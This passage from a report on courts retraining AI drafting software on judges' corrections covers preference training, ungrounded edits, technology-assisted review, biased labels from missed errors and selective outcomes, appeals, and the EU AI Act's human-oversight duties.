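| Version | The model, prompt and search index in use that day | Lets engineers check whether a later version repeats the mistake |
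| Output and stated confidence | Award of $1,900; 80% | Helps to reset thresholds |
| Judge's first view, if the court asked for it | "Notice in time, message of 25 January" | Separates her own opinion from the draft's influence |
| Edit | $1,900 becomes $1,500; two sentences softened | Supplies the correction |
| Reason | "Sink not part of the contract"; none for the sentences | Tells a legal error from a matter of taste |
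| Final decision | Penney wins $1,500 | Supplies the label |
| Appeal | None yet | Shows whether a higher court disagreed |

The input recorded with each correction has to be the exact material the software received, including any pages it failed to convert. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the software misread a contract or never received it. The appeal entry must stay open for months, and if a higher court reverses the judgment, engineers should stop using it as a training example.

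When judges are in a hurry, the part of the record they are most likely to skip is the reason for a correction. Choosing a reason from a short menu (wrong fact, wrong law, missing fact, discretion, style) would take a few seconds and still separate factual corrections from stylistic edits. The record also contains private material, and a model fine-tuned on it may repeat passages, so the court has to decide which files to leave out.

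### Several signals from one case

Different parts of the software can learn from different parts of the same record.

| Signal | From Penney's case | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| New label | $1,500 instead of $1,900 | A model that predicts awards |
| Corrected fact | The message of 25 January, added to the chronology | The summariser |
| Corrected citation | A precedent rejected as "not a consumer sale" | The search tool |
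| Marked rationale | Page 17 of the messages, as proof of notice | A model that selects supporting passages |
| Preference pair | The signed judgment, preferred to the draft | The drafting model |

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) add the amount of editing as a signal. They count the words a user inserted, deleted or replaced and divide by the length of the draft. This "edit cost" is easy to collect, but it measures effort rather than importance. Changing "$1,900" to "$1,500" alters one word, while softening two sentences might alter twenty.

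### Fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning treats the judge's final text as the right answer. For each case, the model receives the file *x* and assigns a probability to every word of the final text *w*, given the words before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of:

L = −log π(w | x)

Here π(w | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. The method is simple, but the model wrote most of the text in a lightly edited judgment. If the judge changed 30 words out of 1,000, training on the other 970 mostly reinforces how the model already writes. Training also leaves out the rejected draft, so nothing marks those 30 words as the important ones.

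Preference training uses both texts. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before the training, πᵣ. With *w* for the preferred text and *l* for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is:

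L = −log σ(β × m)

m = log [π(w | x) / πᵣ(w | x)] − log [π(l | x) / πᵣ(l | x)]

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* measures how far training has moved the model towards the judge's text and away from the draft. When training starts, the two models are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

Suppose training makes Penney's signed judgment about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of 2) and the draft about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The margin is then 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, σ(0.1 × 5) is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. If training had moved the model the wrong way, to a margin of −5, the loss would be about 0.97. Pairs the model ranks wrongly also get more weight in the next update.

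β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At β = 0.5, the same margin of 5 gives a loss of only 0.08, so the model has little left to gain from moving further.

A preference pair records that the judge preferred her version, but not why. If she removed the sink from the award and softened two sentences, the model might learn only the softer tone. Engineers could instead build one pair for each reason in the log, so that one pair differs only in the award and another only in tone.

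Misra and colleagues compared the methods on summaries and emails. The users were language models with hidden style preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. "Strong" users edited a draft to meet all their preferences, and "weak" users edited it to meet only some. The table gives the average edit cost for summaries after training, when a strong user edited every model's drafts. Lower is better, and a value above 1 means the user changed more words than the draft contained.

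| Training method | Trained on strong users' edits | Trained on weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both, in one combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked well only with strong users, who fixed everything, because the trained model reproduces any faults left in the edited text. A judge who corrects the award but leaves clumsy reasoning in place is a weak user in this sense. Preference training requires only that the edits improve the text, but on strong users' summaries it did worse than no training at all. On emails, it did better than supervised fine-tuning with both strong and weak users, and the combined loss did no better than preference training alone.

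The researchers also kept several trained models and had the software learn, during use, which one received the fewest edits. This approach had the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings. It would be risky in a court, where a judge may leave a draft unedited because there was no time to read it. The study involved no human users and tested style rather than law, so it is better evidence of the methods' weaknesses than of the gains a court could expect.

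### Edits that add facts from outside the file

Closer evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians now routinely correct software-drafted notes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial drafting tool. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, which added or changed something the software's input did not support. The clinician might have known about a new test result or a conversation in the corridor.

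Such an edit can be accurate and still be a bad training example. Suppose Penney's judge adds that the fitter hesitated before answering. She saw this at the hearing, but the transcript does not show it. A model trained to produce her final text from the file would have to invent that sentence. After enough such examples, it could learn to describe how witnesses behaved even when nothing in the file records it.

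Real clinical edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the edited drafts.

| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy against the patient's notes (1 to 5) |
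|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 before, 0.359 after | 2.32 before, 2.14 after |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 before, 0.380 after | 3.39 before, 1.94 after |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 before, 0.363 after | 2.92 before, 1.95 after |

All three models came to write more like clinicians but became less faithful to the notes. A court that compared its drafts only with judges' final texts would notice the drafts becoming more like judges' writing, but not that they had become less faithful to their sources.

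To fix this, the researchers split each pair of texts into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that serve a single purpose, and undid the unsuitable ones before training. When they removed the ungrounded edits, the models kept most of their gains with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked the drafts for ten patients and judged the untrained model's drafts better grounded than those of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. They judged the drafts from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded as the untrained model's in nine.

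A stricter filter also removed "personal" edits, which reflect one clinician's habits. The benefit of this was less clear, perhaps because the software could hardly identify such edits. Its labels matched the experts' for 78% of edits in the Gemma drafts on whether the notes supported the edit, but for only 13 of 25 edits on whether the edit was personal. A court would have the same trouble classifying the two softened sentences, and a reason from the judge would help more than a better classifier. The experiment used partly artificial edits and small models, and Jeong and colleagues leave legal documents to future work.

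### Changes that need no retraining

Many corrections are instructions in disguise, and a court can act on them without touching the model.

| Mistake in Penney's case | Change |
|---|---|
| The chronology missed a text message | Checklist: "Find the first written complaint in any exhibit, including messages" |
| The search returned a sale between two companies | Retrieval: label precedents as consumer or commercial, and filter by type |
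| The award included a sink | Prompt: "Match each item in a quote to the contract" |
| The transcript had "did" for "didn't" | Threshold: flag more words that the speech software is unsure about |

One correction is enough to justify a change like these, whereas fine-tuning usually takes hundreds of examples or more. Anyone can read the new instruction, and staff can delete it the same day if it causes trouble. Changes in the law should be handled this way too, since replacing a repealed statute in the database is quicker and safer than training a model to stop using it. But instructions accumulate. A prompt with eighty rules is hard to follow, and a rule written for worktops may mislead the software about roofs.

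Some judges' offices could start collecting corrections without engineers. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), the Louisiana appeals judge's framework, has staff record each AI error and the types of argument the software handled poorly, and save these notes for the whole office. Thomson Reuters' *The three question AI retro for judges* suggests spending half an hour each month asking whether AI saved time, where it erred and which prompts to reuse. Like a training set built from edits, these notes cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

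A court can also look for unclear instructions before they cause errors. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several models label the same text, and their disagreements show which instructions need an expert's attention. A language model proposes new wording, and the expert edits it. If some models counted a text message as "written notice" and others did not, a judge could settle the question once by stating in the checklist whether it counts.

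### Active learning and review for safety

Engineers who want to retrain a model can wait for corrections or ask for particular ones. In active learning, the system selects the cases whose labels would improve the model most and sends them to a person to label. The simplest method chooses the cases on which the model is least confident. Better methods also account for how many other cases resemble each one.

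The cases most useful for training the model are often not the ones that most need a judge. The three claims below are invented. Expected harm is the model's expected loss from the deferral rule, based on its stated confidence.

| Claim | Confidence | Harm if wrong | Expected harm | Similar claims this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an emailed photograph is written notice | 52% | $300 | $144 | 400 |
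| Repossession of a family's van | 93% | $20,000 | $1,400 | 50 |
| Damage to an antique organ | 60% | $9,000 | $3,600 | None |

Active learning would select the photograph case first, since one ruling on it could improve 400 later drafts. A court concerned with safety would review the organ case first and the van case second, even though the software would learn almost nothing from the organ case, and a system that looks for doubtful cases would probably never select the van case for review.

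Active learning selects the cases whose labels are expected to improve the model most, which may not be the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If a court used active learning to fill its only review queue, its judges could spend their time on low-risk cases while riskier ones went unreviewed. The court could avoid this by collecting training labels on closed cases, where no litigant is waiting, and choosing live cases for review according to risk.

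### Technology-assisted review in litigation

Litigation lawyers have used a similar loop for more than a decade. Before a trial, a party may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the dispute. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, define technology-assisted review as active learning with a human in the loop for finding relevant documents in large collections. A typical review runs as follows:

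1. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or not relevant.
2. A model learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents.
3. Lawyers read the highest-ranked documents and label them.
4. The model retrains on the new labels and ranks the rest again. This continues until a stopping rule ends the review.

In this work, the documents useful for training the model are mostly the ones the lawyers need to review. The lawyers want relevant documents, and the model ranks those most likely to be relevant first. Some reviews instead stop training at a certain point and use the finished model to select what the lawyers will read.

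Lawyers judge the result mainly by recall, the share of relevant documents they found. Precision is the share of reviewed documents that are relevant, and elusion is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. If 1,000 documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant, and lawyers review 3,000 and find 800 of the relevant ones, recall is 80% and precision is about 27%. Elusion is only about 3% (200 of the 7,000 unreviewed documents), even though the lawyers missed a fifth of the relevant documents.

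A recent dispute over recall shows how much the result depends on who supplies the labels. A case study by Redgrave LLP compared an older learning tool with a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, using an expert's labels on a random sample of 1,000 as the standard. The study reported recall of 64.4% for the older tool and 87.7% for the generative AI tool.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) shows that the two figures measure different tasks. With the older tool, a document counted as found only if junior contract lawyers had also labelled it relevant. Those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, so no tool could have reached a recall much above 66%. The table compares the tools on equal terms.

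| Who has the final say | Recall, older tool | Recall, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

The older tool had selected about three-quarters of the collection, which makes the 97.2% less impressive. A more economical method learned from only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels and roughly matched generative AI. It also agreed with the expert slightly more than the contract lawyers did, with an overlap of 0.361 compared with their 0.322. Overlap is the number of documents that both sides call relevant divided by the number that at least one side does.

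Cormack and Grossman developed that method themselves, and the data come from one case with only 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample. Still, the comparison shows that a modest number of labels from ordinary lawyers can train a useful model, at least for a yes-or-no question.

Checking repeatedly whether to stop a review can make it look more complete than it is. Under a common rule, lawyers label a random sample in advance and stop as soon as the review has found the target share of the sample's relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proves that this rule falls short of the target on average. In the paper's simplest example, where every document is relevant and the target is 50%, a sample of ten gives an average recall of about 0.5 × 10/11, or 45%.

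The corrected rule requires the review to find more of the relevant documents in the sample before it stops. To be 95% confident of 80% recall with 14 relevant documents in the sample, the review must find all 14. The chance that all 14 turn up before it reaches 80% recall is about 0.8¹⁴, or 4%. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, finding 87 is enough. The larger sample takes more work to label but usually saves work overall, because the review can stop at an average recall of about 86% instead of about 93%.

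### Results published by courts

No court appears to have published the results of retraining a model on its judges' edits, so there is no public measurement of whether such retraining improves judicial drafts, by how much, or for how long. Some courts may have retrained models without disclosing it, because vendors treat their methods as trade secrets and case files are confidential.

The closest examples to training on judges' corrections use other data. The American Arbitration Association refined its AI Arbitrator with examples labelled by experts, but its launch announcement gives no results of retraining on arbitrators' later edits. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 2,000 finished Chinese judgments. On similar cases, one model's score for prison terms rose from 0.638 to 0.669, and its score for naming the right charge rose from 0.935 to 0.950. On a different collection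 of cases, its score for prison terms also improved, but its score for charges fell from 0.819 to 0.799. The other model improved on both collections. A court that trains software on its own judgments could therefore make it worse on unfamiliar cases.

Current pilots may not fill the gap. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and research memos. Los Angeles has a contract for about $314,000, but its officials would not describe in detail how they will evaluate the tool. The company told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias, but had not published the results.

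### Testing before release

A retrained model can lose abilities the old one had, so a court should test every new version on held-out cases, meaning closed cases that engineers kept out of the training data. All the documents from a case and any related claims must stay together, either in the training data or in the test set. If Penney's neighbour sued Dunmore over the same batch of stone, training on one claim would reveal part of the answer to the other. As with confidence thresholds, the test cases should come from a later period than the training cases.

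Both versions should be tested on the same cases. Suppose the old version gets 340 of 400 right and the new one gets 352. That net gain of three percentage points could come from correcting 30 old errors and making 18 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Someone should also read the 18 new errors. If most of them hurt defendants without lawyers, the court has good reason to keep the old version despite the new version's better total.

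The clinical experiment suggests measuring at least two things separately: how closely the drafts match the judges' own texts, and how well the file supports the drafts. The court should set a minimum for each before it sees the results. It also needs fresh test cases from time to time. Engineers who try ten versions on the same 400 cases and release the first to pass are repeating the mistake in the common stopping rule, because one version may pass by luck.

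The court has to use the version it tested. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the test results no longer apply, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. Changing the prompt or search index also creates a new version, and each new version needs new confidence thresholds.

The court should keep the previous version of the system ready, with its prompt, index and thresholds, and decide in advance what would make it switch back. For example, it might switch back if judges start correcting dates twice as often. Switching back stops new errors but doesn't correct cases already decided with the faulty version. To list the judgments it must check again, the court needs the version entry in each correction record.

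## Why corrections can be misleading labels

A court that retrains its software on its judges' corrections usually treats an accepted output as right and a changed one as wrong. Both assumptions were wrong in Ruth Penney's claim, where the judge accepted a faulty transcript and softened two sentences that had no mistakes.

### Missed errors make the software look better

Suppose the software drafts 1,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. The judges correct 60% of the wrong drafts and don't introduce errors into the right ones.

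| Draft | Judge's response | Number | Label in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 800 | Right |
| Wrong | Changed | 120 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Accepted | 80 | Right |

After review, 80 final decisions (8%) are wrong. If engineers score the software against the final decisions, it matches 880 of them, so it appears to be 88% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. With an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the calculation is:

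Apparent accuracy = 1 − e × c = 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88

The software therefore appears more accurate when judges miss more of its errors. It would appear 82% accurate if they caught 90% of the errors, and 96% accurate if they caught only 20%.

Harmful overrides instead lower the software's apparent accuracy. If the judges also replaced 80 right drafts with wrong decisions, they would have changed 200 drafts in total, and the software would appear 80% accurate. This is the true figure, but 160 of the final decisions would be wrong, so a believable accuracy score is not evidence that the labels are good.

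The 80 missed errors also do more harm in training than 80 random mistakes would. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but these all match what the software already writes. Suppose retraining removes every type of error the judges caught and keeps every type they missed. On 1,000 similar cases, the new version would make 80 errors, all of them hard for these judges to spot, and if they missed them again, the log would show no errors.

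*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 online workers. The workers assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to quotations from community conversations. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when its output was compared with labels from workers who had no help, and 0.79 when the same output was compared with labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

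The suggestions also increased agreement among the workers. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they had not seen its suggestions, but 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. Some of the increase may have been an improvement, because the themes were open to interpretation and a suggestion could remind workers of something they had overlooked. Judges may also resist suggestions better than online workers. Still, agreement among reviewers who have all seen the same draft is weak evidence that the draft is right.

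Repeated retraining can make the problem worse. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records and a model that predicted which patients would die. When the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to a death, assuming the patient would have received only palliative care. When the doctor always trusted the model, the rate of false alarms rose with each update. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, stayed about the same, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

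The rise was much smaller when the simulated doctors were sceptical. It was steepest when the researchers updated the model on only the newest data, and less steep when they kept the original training data in every update. A court could likewise keep the decisions its judges made before the software arrived. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), describes the end point as a model that predicts its own outputs. It found that a variety of learning techniques could not handle labels corrupted in this way.

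### Outcomes and corrections that nobody observes

The selective labels problem, which complicated the Dane County bail trial, also affects training data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that whether a court observes a defendant's behaviour depends on the defendant's ability to pay as well as the judge's decision, since a defendant who cannot pay bail may stay in jail.

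Suppose 100 defendants have identical entries in the court's records. At the hearings, the judge learns that 40 of them have no stable home, and she detains those 40. Six of the 60 she releases miss their next hearing, so a model trained on these outcomes learns a risk of 10%. If half of the detained defendants would also have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 26%. But nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done, so the data show only that the rate lies between 6%, if none of the 40 would have missed court, and 46%, if all of them would have.

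*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges when judges act on information outside the record. Its single figures require two assumptions: that release is unrelated to the outcome among defendants with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption is false in the example because the judge knew about the defendants' housing.

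Researchers can narrow the range if the court assigns cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. The lenient judge's cases reveal the outcomes of about 30 people whom the strict judge would have detained. This comparison leaves out the 10 whom even the lenient judge detains. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this approach.

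*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes for cases that experts consistently decide the same way. If every judge detains a certain type of defendant, the method labels that type high-risk. This provides labels for defendants whom no judge releases, such as those the law makes ineligible for bail. But if the judges all share a prejudice, the labels will contain it too.

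Judges can correct only the drafts they review, so an uncorrected draft may still be wrong. Suppose a court's software sends 300 doubtful drafts to judges and clears another 700 without review, 35 of which are wrong. If engineers count every uncorrected draft as right, they mislabel those 35. If they train the software only on the 300 reviewed drafts, the training data includes none of its confident mistakes.

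### The gap between the label and the target

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework for finding such faults before training. It separates the target that people care about, Y*, from the label in the data, Y. For bail, Y* might be reoffending and Y might be rearrest. The model uses recorded facts, X, while the person deciding also knows unrecorded facts, Z. The decision, D, may affect both Y* and Y.

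The framework identifies five sources of bias. It covers predictions and excludes software that generates text, so the last column below is an extension.

| Source of bias | In bail data | In a log of corrected drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Rearrest stands in for reoffending | An edit stands in for an error |
| Intervention effects | Supervision prevents some missed hearings | The draft influences the text the judge signs |
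| Selective labels | Outcomes are missing for people in jail | Corrections are missing for drafts nobody read |
| Selection bias | Groups that judges often detain are rare in the data | Cases the software finds easy are rare among reviewed drafts |
| Confounding | The judge learns something at the hearing that affects both release and risk | A witness's manner affects both the judge's edit and the right result |

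An accurate prediction can look wrong when people act on it and prevent the predicted outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses risk scores that already guide decisions. If a high score leads to help that prevents the bad outcome, an updated score may rate similar people as low risk. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes the model may have affected could reduce the problem in medicine. In a court that uses software for every draft, this would remove nearly all the new data.

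Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks, including the Oracle Test, a thought experiment about what concerns would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. Even a model that perfectly predicted what Penney's judge would sign would describe an inspection that never took place.

Another check is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a conclusion depends on an uncertain assumption. In the example of 1,000 drafts, a court would see only the 88%. If it believed its judges missed errors in 2% to 10% of drafts and never made a correct one wrong, it could conclude the software's accuracy was between 78% and 86%. Engineers can also test a model against labels it was not trained on. If a model trained on edits matches other edits well but independent decisions poorly, the edits are probably a poor measure of legal quality.

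### Experts who mark different facts

Even careful experts can label the same case differently. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases. For each Convention article at issue, the specialists predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction, producing 76 pairs of annotations.

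The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the experts agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.24, and no pair of experts scored above 0.56.

The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. With those lengths and a kappa of 0.24, the experts would agree on about 80% of the words, mostly ones that neither had marked. Both would have marked only about 150 of the same words. A model could learn one expert's markings well and still look poor to the other expert.

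Some of the disagreement came from a vague task. Average kappa was 0.28 when the Court's database listed the allegation and 0.09 when the database omitted it. The researchers had added the missing allegations by hand, but the specialists still wanted to know which allegations were the main ones. Agreement was also low for Article 6, on fair trials, which has many parts. Clearer questions might therefore help more than extra annotators.

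Xu and colleagues expected their two experts to agree less on cases that had divided the Strasbourg judges, but the experts agreed more on them (0.34 compared with 0.22). They suggest that the law on those points may have settled by the time the experts read the cases. This explanation is only a possibility, because the study had just two experts and 40 cases.

### How consistent judges are

Engineers could safely combine judges' corrections if the judges followed the same rules. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and analysed 21 magistrates. Each magistrate could grant a personal bond, which requires no money in advance, or demand a secured one. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's decisions, using at most five questions to reach an answer, about facts such as age,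 earlier warrants and criminal history.

For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85% of decisions. This overstates how predictable they were, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good simple model could explain. Personal bonds were also rare, so a rule that always refused one would have matched 82.5% of the original decisions. Balanced accuracy, a fairer measure that gives the two outcomes equal weight, ranged from 75% to 93% for four magistrates whose trees the researchers describe.

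The removed cases show how labels can mislead. The researchers read 100 of them and attributed them all to faulty or missing information. On one form, someone had ticked more than one type of bond, and the recorded decision contradicted the magistrate's comments. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or how violent an assault had been.

Manchanda and colleagues also compared pairs of similar cases. The outcomes matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. If every magistrate had granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases without looking at the facts, the outcomes would have matched 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, but a coin toss is the wrong comparison when one outcome is much more common.

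By this rough standard, the 76% is less impressive than it looks, and the 55% suggests that some magistrates grant personal bonds far more often than others. Some of the differences may be justified, since the researchers could match cases only on recorded facts. But a model trained on the decisions of all 21 magistrates could learn an average rule that none of them follows.

### Style, law and discretion

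How an edit should be used depends on its type. Penney's judge made a stylistic edit when she softened two sentences, and a legal one when she rejected a precedent because it concerned a sale between companies. Suppose she had also changed the draft to give Dunmore Joinery 60 days to pay instead of 14, and the law allowed either. That edit would be a matter of discretion, and neither it nor the draft would be wrong.

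When a judge edits a draft for style, the software can apply her preference to her own later drafts, but there is little reason to apply it to her colleagues' drafts. An edit to a point of law can improve everyone's drafts once somebody has confirmed that it is correct. When a judge changes something within her discretion, such as a payment period, the edit should not count as a correction. The software could instead leave the period blank or list the lawful options and the relevant facts.

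Treating discretion as error can gradually remove lawful differences. Suppose ten judges decide the same number of cases, and seven usually allow 60 days while three allow 14. A model trained to give the most common answer writes "60 days" in every draft. If the three judges tire of changing it and accept it half the time, the next set of labels shows 60 days in 85% of cases. The court's practice now looks more settled, although no judge has changed her mind about what is fair.

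When an appeal court has settled a point of law, its ruling should count for more than any number of edits. If the point is unsettled, the software can present both views. It shouldn't choose between them by counting edits, because a judge who rewrites every draft would have more influence than one who changes only serious errors. Engineers can limit the number of examples from each judge, but the judges should decide which corrections apply to everyone and publish their reasons. Otherwise the engineers would be making legal policy when they choose training data.

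### Reversal on appeal

A reversal is a useful second label because it comes from judges with authority to correct the first decision. They usually hear arguments from both sides and give reasons that engineers can use to identify the mistake. But only some losing parties have the money or legal advice to appeal. Appeal courts also typically defer to the first judge, as Manchanda and colleagues note, so they may uphold a decision they would not have made.

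The invented figures below use the 1,000 decisions from the first example, 80 of which are wrong. The losing party appeals 15% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. The appeal court reverses half of the wrong decisions it hears and about one in 20 of the right ones.

| Result | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Upheld | 6 | 44 | 12% |
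| Never appealed | 68 | 874 | 7% |

The court reversed only six of the 80 errors. The upheld decisions also contain a larger share of errors than the decisions nobody appealed, because losing parties appealed wrong decisions more often and the court deferred to some of those decisions. Engineers who treated "upheld" as proof of quality would choose worse labels than average.

A reversal may also result from new evidence or a later change in the law, in which case the first judge made no mistake on the material she had. The court should record the grounds of each reversal and use as labels only the reversals that show an error in the original decision. This requires a lawyer to read each appeal judgment, and the label may not be available until years after the draft.

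### Remedies and their costs

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors and unread drafts count as right | Random audits of accepted and cleared drafts | Judges' time, and large samples if errors are rare |
| The draft influences the correction | Blind second decisions | A full decision instead of a quick review |
| One person's view becomes the standard | Several independent labels per case | Two or three times the work |
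| Style, law and discretion look alike | Reason codes | A few seconds per edit, and some careless choices |
| The law has changed | Retirement of old labels | Fewer examples, and further retraining |

A random audit can estimate how many errors the ordinary log misses. Suppose judges re-examine 70 of the 700 cleared drafts and find four errors. Each audited draft represents ten, so the estimate is 40 errors. But the sample is small, so the true number could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 100.

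An auditor who sees the draft may miss the same errors as the first judge. In a blind second decision, another judge decides the case from the original file without seeing the draft or the first decision. The 880 accepted drafts in the first example include 80 wrong ones, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about nine wrong drafts. If the second judge reaches the right result in 90% of cases, she will disagree with about eight of the nine wrong drafts and about nine of the 91 right ones.

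A third judge must then resolve those 17 disagreements, and should mark any that are lawful differences rather than errors. At two hours for each blind decision and one hour for each disagreement, the audit takes 217 hours. Rereading 100 drafts for 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. A court could reserve blind decisions for a small sample and use them to estimate how much its faster audits miss.

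*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' characteristics in text, similarly has annotators record their own answers before they see a language model's. An expert later reviews disagreements. The model found some examples that the annotators had overlooked, so showing its output afterwards can still be useful.

Several labels per case reduce the effect of individual mistakes if the labellers work independently. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of yes-or-no cases. The gain is smaller if they all overlook the same recording. Agreeing on the question also takes time. Namazov and colleagues had legal experts label three pilot decisions separately for their study of Strasbourg rationales, then meet to resolve disagreements and revise the guidelines. When judges still disagree after such a process, the court should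 keep all their answers, because a majority label would hide that the question is open.

Reason codes, which judges choose from a short menu, take little effort by comparison. But a hurried judge may always choose the first item, so the court should occasionally compare the codes with the edits.

The court needs to know which legal provision each label relied on so that it can retire the right ones when the law changes. If a new statute required notice by letter, labels based on accepting notice by text message would be wrong for new claims, but corrections to chronologies would still be valid. Older claims might remain under the old law, so the software would also need the date from which the new rule applied. Deleting a label from the database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Engineers would have to go back to a version from before that training and retrain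 it on the remaining labels.

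## Rules on human review and the case against relying on the judge alone

Most courts' rules on AI make the judge who signs a decision responsible for checking what the software contributed to it. European Union law also places duties on the software's supplier and the court that uses it. Some legal scholars argue that review by the judge is too weak a safeguard, even when she takes it seriously. They would change who oversees the software or which tasks it does.

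### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including software that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. The Act's recital on this category, quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), also covers dispute resolution outside the courts but excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments.

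The legal research and the draft judgment in Ruth Penney's claim would clearly fall inside the category. The transcript is harder to classify because transcription looks like administration, but one wrong word can change a finding of fact.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome, for example because they only perform a preparatory task. A supplier might claim this exemption for a file summary. The claim would be weak for Penney's chronology, since she might well have lost if the judge had accepted it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays high-risk even with a person between the software and the decision if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

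These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including judicial tools. In the Act, the supplier of a tool is the "provider" and the court using it is the "deployer", so a court that builds its own software is both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | In Penney's court |
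|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | The log could show which exhibits the software processed |
| 13, transparency | Provider | Supply instructions on accuracy, limits and proper use | The court could learn that the software often misses text messages |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the court to carry out | Let people understand, override and stop the system | The judge can discard the draft and write her own |
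| 26, use | Court | Assign trained overseers with authority and support; monitor the system; keep logs for at least six months; tell the people affected | The court trains its overseers and tells Penney about the software |

Article 14 also calls for overseers to interpret the output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the article as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present.

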